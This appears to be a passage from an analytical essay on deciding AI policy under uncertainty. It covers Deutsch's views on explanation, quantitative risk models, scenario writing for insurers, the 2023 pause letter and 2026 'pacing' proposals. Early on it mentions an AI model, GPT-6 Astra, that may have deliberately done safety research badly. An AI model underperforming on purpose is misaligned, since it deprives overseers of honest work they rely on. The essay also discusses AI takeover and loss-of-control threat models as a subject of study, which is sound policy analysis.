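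As Jaffe and Sherburn point out, *TASTE* compares models with experts' preferences, not with the results of trying the proposals. A model that disagrees with the experts could be right, but that possibility doesn't help a company decide whether to trust it.

Poor judgement matters more as AI makes ideas easier to produce. If AI agents produced 1,000 safety proposals, of which ten would work, a reviewer who was right about each proposal 80% of the time would approve about eight of the good ones and 198 of the bad ones. An AI that deliberately did safety research badly, as GPT-6 Astra may have done, would make the reviewer's job even harder.

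AI also speeds up the research that creates the danger. Suppose that at the old pace, safety research would have taken another 20 years and building a dangerous AI another ten. If AI makes both five times as fast, safety research will take four years and dangerous AI will take two, so safety will still come too late. It will come in time only if AI speeds up safety research more than twice as much as it speeds up the dangerous research. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between the two, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion.

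### Is it knowledge in Deutsch's sense?

Deutsch distinguishes explanations from other useful knowledge. A bird's genes contain knowledge of how to build a wing, but no theory of flight. The agents' methods may be the same kind of knowledge, since the agents found them largely by trying many variations and keeping whatever scored best.

The British navy began issuing lemon juice to its sailors in 1795, and scurvy almost disappeared from its ships. In the 1860s it switched to West Indian limes, which were cheaper and just as sour. The limes contained much less vitamin C, which nobody had discovered yet, and in 1875 an Arctic expedition that relied on lime juice came down with scurvy. A safety method that works on today's models for unknown reasons could fail in the same way when the models change.

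The agents did have to give reasons. Before seeing any results, each wrote a short paper that described its method and why it should work, and it couldn't change the paper afterwards. Researchers could use these papers to test whether the agents had understood anything, by working out from the stated reason where a method ought to fail and checking whether it does. If the method works just as well where the reason doesn't apply, then the reason doesn't explain why the method works.

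Jaffe and Sherburn looked for originality more directly, using an AI grader to check 540 of the models' final submissions, and about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs, for any component that didn't already exist in the literature. The grader found none, but the human experts' submissions didn't contain any either, so this test can't distinguish the models from the experts.

Deutsch came closer to naming a test of his own at an event in Berlin in September 2025. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked him to imagine that GPT-8 had solved quantum gravity, the problem of reconciling quantum mechanics with Einstein's theory of gravity. Altman asked whether Deutsch would be convinced if it could also tell the story of how it did so and why it had chosen that problem. Deutsch said he would.

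The proofs of 2026 partly meet this standard. Deutsch used to attribute chatbots' clever conversation to their programmers, but no programmer could have given OpenAI's model the solution to Navier–Stokes, because nobody had one. However, people chose the problems, since Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis were both on the list of Millennium Prize Problems. The story Altman described would also be weak evidence by itself, because a language model is trained on thousands of scientists' accounts of their discoveries and could write a convincing one about work it had done in some other way. Interpretability tools might eventually show whether such a story was true.

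Deutsch's doubts about whether today's systems can create explanations offer no reassurance that the missing knowledge will arrive in time. If he's right, these systems could still become capable enough to be dangerous, but they couldn't supply the explanations he thinks safety requires. People would have to find those themselves, at human speed, while AI accelerated other work.

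## How should decisions be made while understanding is incomplete?

An AI company with a finished model has to release it, change it or hold it back without waiting for a theory of what it will do, and governments have to decide which of these choices to allow. The standard probabilistic procedure is to multiply each possible harm by its probability and compare the total with the cost of prevention. Masrani describes an alternative in which people propose options, criticise them and act on the one that survives.

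### Multiplying out a cyberattack

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) adapts the first procedure to AI in six steps. The example and figures below are invented.

1. Choose an attacker, a target and a method. Here, criminal gangs use fraudulent emails to get into small firms' computers and hold their data to ransom.
2. Break the risk into factors: the number of gangs, the attacks each makes in a year, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the damage if it does.
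3. Estimate the factors without AI. With 100 gangs, 20 attacks each, a 5% success rate and $1 million of damage per success, the total is $100 million a year.
4. Choose a measurable sign of how much an AI model would help the gangs, such as its score on a test of hacking skill.
5. Ask experts how a model with a given score would change each factor. If there would be 150 gangs making 40 attacks each with a 10% success rate, the damage rises to $600 million.
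6. Replace the single figures with the experts' ranges, and have a computer draw values from those ranges thousands of times. The result is a spread of possible totals, from which one can say, for example, that damage has a 90% chance of exceeding $200 million.

None of the factors more than doubled in this example, but the damage rose sixfold. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the method to real kinds of attack. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated how much AI would help the attackers. Language models also made estimates, and as another check, one expert reviewed these for implausible values.

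Masrani could accept much of this, because the third step can use records of past attacks. The fifth step is expert judgement, but events can show that it was wrong. As Murray and colleagues point out, if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and damage hardly rises, the model clearly needs correcting. A prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to refute.

Most such models treat the factors as independent, a weakness that Fukushima exposed in reactor safety studies. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) objects that this assumption is rarely justified. Suppose an attack has four stages, and the chance of success at each is either 10% or 50%, depending on how good AI turns out to be at hacking. If the two cases are equally likely, the average for each stage is 30%, and treating the stages as independent gives the whole attack a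 0.8% chance of success. But an AI that is good at one stage is probably good at the others. If all four stages are at 10% or all four are at 50%, the average chance of a successful attack is 3.1%, almost four times as high.

Another difficulty is that the baseline is disappearing. Once most criminals use AI, nobody can observe how much damage they would do without it.

Murray and colleagues also intend their method to cover loss of control over AI, but have tested it mainly on cyberattacks. For an AI takeover, the third step has no records to use, so experts would have to supply nearly every figure. The method would have the same problem as Carlsmith's six steps, though it would show more clearly which figures the experts disagreed about.

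### Thresholds

American aviation rules require failures that would prevent a plane from flying and landing safely to happen less than once per billion flight hours. One plane would have to fly non-stop for about 114,000 years to fly a billion hours. A manufacturer can show that a design meets the limit by testing the parts and combining their failure rates.

AI companies' safety frameworks mostly set a different kind of threshold, based on what a model can do. The company adds safeguards once a model has a specified capability, such as giving "meaningful uplift" to someone making a biological weapon. Testers can check a capability threshold, and it directs attention to a specific danger, as Deutsch would like. But it doesn't establish how likely anyone is to use the capability, or how much risk remains once the safeguards are in place.

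The European Union's code of practice for the most advanced models goes further on paper by calling for companies to model and estimate the risks with "state of the art" methods. Jackson and colleagues note that the code doesn't define these methods and that researchers don't agree on what they are. Companies may also express their estimates in words. California's law SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion of damage. These figures describe the size of the harm and set no limit on its probability.

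Regulators can't apply the aviation rule directly to AI, because a neural network has no parts with known failure rates. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) adds that an AI can fail in ways its designers never considered. It compares assessing an AI to assessing a control system that might rewrite its own logic while running. The paper proposes estimating both probability and severity in broad bands, each covering roughly a factor of ten. Assessors trace the routes from a capability to a harm, place each route in these bands, and record their evidence and assumptions. The results go into a report card for decision-makers.

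A probability band reflects an assessor's uncertainty better than a precise figure does, and critics can challenge the written assumptions. But an assessor who has no basis for choosing between 1% and 2% may have no better basis for choosing between bands.

A third method uses a *Bayesian network*, a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. It can represent defences as well as attacks, and calculate the chance that harm will exceed a regulator's limit. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary network can't represent a loop, such as defenders fixing a hole and attackers responding by finding another, and that it needs many estimates. An event with ten yes-or-no causes, for example, needs a probability for each of their 1,024 possible combinations.

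### Choosing by criticism

Masrani sets out his alternative in *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, part of an exchange of letters about how to make decisions. People first propose possible actions, with an argument for each. They then criticise the actions as hard as they can and invite others to do the same. They repeat both stages for as long as the decision's importance warrants, then choose the action that has best withstood criticism. If more than one is left, they keep going.

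He developed this partly in reply to a story by Alexander, in which a flying saucer is approaching the Earth and the President's advisers ask what to do. Alexander argues that if the President can't use probabilities without a model, he can't decide anything. In reality he would alert the military and not the banana plantations, which implies that he thinks an attack is more likely than a request for bananas. Masrani replies that the President needn't assign a probability to either. He would think of alerting the plantations, see that this would achieve nothing, and drop the idea.

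Masrani is right that people can reject bad options this way, but choosing how far to go with a good one is harder. If the President puts every aircraft on alert for a month, he has none left for other duties. To decide whether that is justified, he has to weigh how likely an attack is as well as how bad it would be, even if he doesn't write down a percentage.

The method's main strength is producing new options. When a friend asked Masrani whether to quit his job, Masrani asked whether the friend could go part-time, take leave, or change whatever was making him unhappy. Someone following the standard procedure would have compared only quitting and staying. The argument about AI has often been limited in the same way, with one side defending a halt and the other full speed.

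The weakest part of this approach is the instruction to keep criticising the options until only one is left. A person thinking about his job can take another month, but a company whose rival is about to release a model may have to act before the argument is over. Someone must then decide when to stop criticising, and that depends on how dangerous it would be to wait.

Masrani treats an expected value calculation as one possible criticism of a plan, and a sound one when the outcomes are clear and the trial can be repeated many times, as in the game of Go. Ransom attacks come fairly close to meeting these conditions, but human extinction is far from meeting them. He writes that he first decided to do nothing about unaligned AI, that Yudkowsky, Alexander and others successfully criticised this decision, and that working on the problem is the most defensible choice. This is hard to reconcile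 with his interview with Shapira, in which he compared AI doom to the Mayan apocalypse, though he may have changed his mind.

### Storytellers and insurers

Both procedures depend on somebody thinking of the danger. The American government makes insurers practise this for terrorism. It once asked them to suppose that a car bomb had exploded at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11am on a Tuesday, spreading radioactive caesium up to ten kilometres downwind. No such attack has ever happened, but the insurers had to estimate what they would pay for damaged property, lost business and injured workers.

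*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes doing the same for AI. One group would write a detailed story of a catastrophe, and a separate group of underwriters, who price risks for insurers, would estimate its probability and cost. The organisers would combine the underwriters' estimates with those for past disasters, publish the story and the revised total, and commission another story. In one example, a terrorist uses an AI to design a nerve agent and leaves traces of it in New York subway cars.

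Keeping the groups apart matters because a vivid story seems more probable than it is. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) warns that experts may overestimate a danger just because it has been in the news. An underwriter who didn't write the story has less reason to be attached to it.

Carpenter and colleagues also calculate what people miss if they study only disasters that have occurred. Suppose the imagined disasters would happen once every 50 years on average and cost $500 billion each time, for an expected loss of $10 billion a year. An analyst with only a 20% chance of considering them will, on average, leave out $8 billion of that annual loss.

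This calculation relies on the underwriters being right on average, which nobody can check until one of the disasters happens. If the writers and the underwriters have the same fears, separating them won't help, and Carpenter and colleagues accept that exaggerated estimates could then lead a regulator to block a technology without good reason. They also warn that people who have imagined many disasters may become too confident that they have thought of everything, a point Deutsch would emphasize.

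He should object less to the stories themselves. A detailed story shows where someone could step in. In the subway example, the AI company could watch for requests to design cheap poisons, and the police could then check the laboratories able to make them. We can see that these steps would make the attack harder without knowing how probable it is.

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) use no probabilities. They trace how a failure might grow into the end of humanity and look for barriers that would stop it at each stage. Each step needs its own evidence, so showing that an AI could crash the banks doesn't show that it could kill everyone, including people on remote islands. Deutsch asks for this kind of argument when he wants to discuss what a specific machine would do. This approach can identify five useful barriers, but a government that can afford only two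 of them still has to judge which dangers are greater.

### What a six-month delay buys

In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. If AI's benefits would be spread evenly over the next century, a six-month delay would lose 0.5% of them. The share is similar if we count lives. About 30 million people die every six months, roughly 0.4% of everyone alive, though AI would surely not have saved them all.

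If the risk of catastrophe is *p* and the delay removes a fraction *f* of it, the delay saves *f* × *p* of what is at stake. The delay is worthwhile when *f* × *p* is more than 0.5%.

| Share of the risk that the delay removes | The delay pays if the risk is above |
|---|---|
| Nine tenths | About 0.6% |
| Half | 1% |
| A tenth | 5% |
| None | Never |

Doubling either quantity has the same effect on the result. People have argued about *p* for years but have paid much less attention to *f*, which depends mainly on what researchers could learn in six months and whether anyone would act on it.

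At Hubinger's estimate of 10%, the delay is worthwhile if it removes more than a twentieth of the risk. At the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%, it isn't worthwhile even if it removes all the risk. Someone whose estimate ranges from 1% to 40% doesn't need to narrow it if the delay would remove well over half the risk, because the delay is then worthwhile across the whole range. If the delay would remove only a tenth of the risk, they do need to narrow their estimate.

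The calculation also limits how long to delay. Suppose the risk is 10% and each six-month delay halves whatever remains. The first delay removes five percentage points, the second 2.5, the third 1.25 and the fourth about 0.6. A fifth would remove only 0.3 points, too little to justify it, so it would be right to end the delays after two years. A government that treated the loss as infinite would keep delaying indefinitely.

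Some evidence about AI bears on *f*. OpenAI took about four months to explain emergent misalignment, though its remedy proved incomplete, so six months can be long enough to make progress on a known fault. But a delay does not reveal faults that appear only in stronger models, the faults Yudkowsky and Soares fear most.

### The pause letter

Deutsch refused to sign the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause. He expected problems from AI, but he saw no reason why people wouldn't still face them six months later, "only worse", having gone without the benefits, which would eventually include saved lives. He also thought the pause would give totalitarian governments and organised criminals a chance to catch up, and that the letter confused AI with AGI.

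His argument doesn't require an estimate of the danger. If a delay removes no risk, it is a bad idea whether the risk is 1% or 50%, and if it lets criminals catch up, it adds risk. But he is then forecasting *f*, which depends on what researchers would discover in those six months, and he says nobody can foresee that. The people who signed were also making a forecast. Neither side can avoid this, but they could have argued about which experiments the pause would allow, who would carry them out, and which rivals would ignore it.

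Deutsch compared the signatories to Darwin. In his view, Darwin was right that his theory would have profound and unpredictable effects, possibly including a danger to civilisation, but wrong to delay publishing it. Darwin's case can support arguments for or against delay. Alfred Russel Wallace reached the same theory independently in 1858, so it would have become public before long even if Darwin had stayed silent. But Darwin had spent much of the previous twenty years collecting evidence, which made *On the Origin of Species* far more convincing.

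### Pacing

No leading company paused in 2023. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of such companies made a more cautious request in *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They argue that society may need more time for research, security and oversight, that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody yet has the means to slow everyone down together.

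The signatories asked for tools to delay AI development, and left open when to use them. Such tools can be worth having even if they probably won't be needed. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that later evidence will put the risk at 10%, and that a delay would then halve the risk but sacrifice 0.5% of what is at stake. The delay would save 5%, for a net gain of 4.5%. Since there is only a one-in-five chance of needing the tools, the expected gain from having them is 0.9%, so developing them is worthwhile if it sacrifices less than that.

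It also addresses part of Deutsch's objection, because the employees want a slowdown to cover every leading developer, not just the careful ones. It is fair to ask whether governments could enforce a slowdown and whether criminals could evade it, and research on the tools is the way to find out.

In September, Dario Amodei, writing as Anthropic's chief executive, went further. He argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that spending more on safety was no longer enough, and that companies must improve their models more slowly so that risk prevention has time to keep up. In November, he proposed a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators working inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and control of the overall pace. The speed limit might require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before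 using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

By the same arithmetic, a 90-day wait gives up about 0.25% of what is at stake. If waiting halves the risk, it is worthwhile whenever the initial risk is above 0.5%. But companies would probably have to wait again after each big improvement, and each wait would have to produce enough knowledge to be worthwhile.

Amodei opposes a general pause because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and because he believes people can build it safely. He also holds that the chance of disaster depends on how carefully people proceed and is not fixed like the odds of a dice throw, a view Deutsch could share.

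Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but asks whether the industry should police itself. Amodei's company was ahead of its competitors when he called for everyone to slow down, and a limit on speed tends to protect whoever is ahead. This is a good reason to have somebody else set the limit, but it has no bearing on whether a limit would make people safer.

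### Fire codes

The physicist Michael Nielsen thinks that making AI itself safe is the smaller part of the problem. In his essay *Which Future?*, quoted in *On Existential Risk, and Michael Nielsen's Future* (nescio13, 2026), he points out that people dealt with fire by changing the world around matches, with better materials, inspections and institutions, and not by making the matches safe. For AI, this might mean repairing the software that runs power stations, screening orders for dangerous DNA, and keeping hospitals able to work when their computers fail.

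Deutsch would probably support resilience, because he favours knowledge that protects people from dangers they haven't foreseen. A fire door works whether an arsonist or a faulty wire started the fire, and resilience similarly helps against both a misaligned AI and a human criminal. It offers less protection against an AI far beyond human ability, which could look for gaps the defenders had left.

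Fire codes also develop slowly. New York passed many of its factory safety laws after the Triangle shirtwaist fire killed 146 people in 1911, and engineers have been revising such rules ever since. Nielsen asks readers to imagine that all the technological dangers of the twentieth century had arrived in 1901, including hydrogen bombs, biological weapons, acid rain and the hole in the ozone layer, with an equally difficult set in 1902 and another in 1903. He thinks the world would eventually have collapsed. He expects something similar if AI speeds up technology a hundredfold and institutions learn no faster.

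nescio13 is less gloomy, because countries did manage several of these dangers at the same time, in spite of their rivalries. But they had decades to do it. Scientists warned about the ozone layer in 1974, and governments agreed the Montreal Protocol in 1987. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, makes the same complaint about politics, comparing it to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. Resilience is therefore not quite an alternative to pacing, since it takes time to build. Nielsen has withdrawn his popular online textbook on neural networks because he no longer wants to help train people to work on such systems.

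### Measures that don't need a number

The two approaches recommend many of the same measures, and often need a probability only to settle how far to take them.

| Measure | The case for it without a probability | What a probability would help to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Research on how models work | It may supply the missing explanation | How much to spend |
| Outside testing, and evaluators inside companies | Other people can find a company's mistakes | How good the results must be |
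| Stronger software, DNA screening, backup systems | They protect against many kinds of attacker | Which to do first |
| Tools for slowing down | Nobody can use a brake that doesn't exist | When to use them |
| A long halt, or a ban on publishing powerful models | Only a good explanation of why disaster would follow | Whether the danger justifies the cost |

Deutsch would probably want companies and researchers to carry out most of these measures without new laws, but his objections to the probabilities don't count against the measures. The last row is different because it involves large burdens on people who may not accept the reasons for them. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* gives the example of restricting open models, which anyone can download and adapt. Researchers and small companies would immediately lose something useful to prevent a harm that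 might never occur.

A well-founded probability of catastrophe could justify a measure as costly as a halt, but Yudkowsky and Soares try to justify one by explaining how the machines will behave. If their explanation is right, a halt is necessary whatever the survey results are. Critics who reply that p(doom) is meaningless therefore don't answer this argument; they need to find a fault in the explanation.

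A company that promises to stop if AI development looks too dangerous faces the same choice. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. Outsiders could more easily hold a company to such a promise if it named the test result or probability that would lead it to stop.
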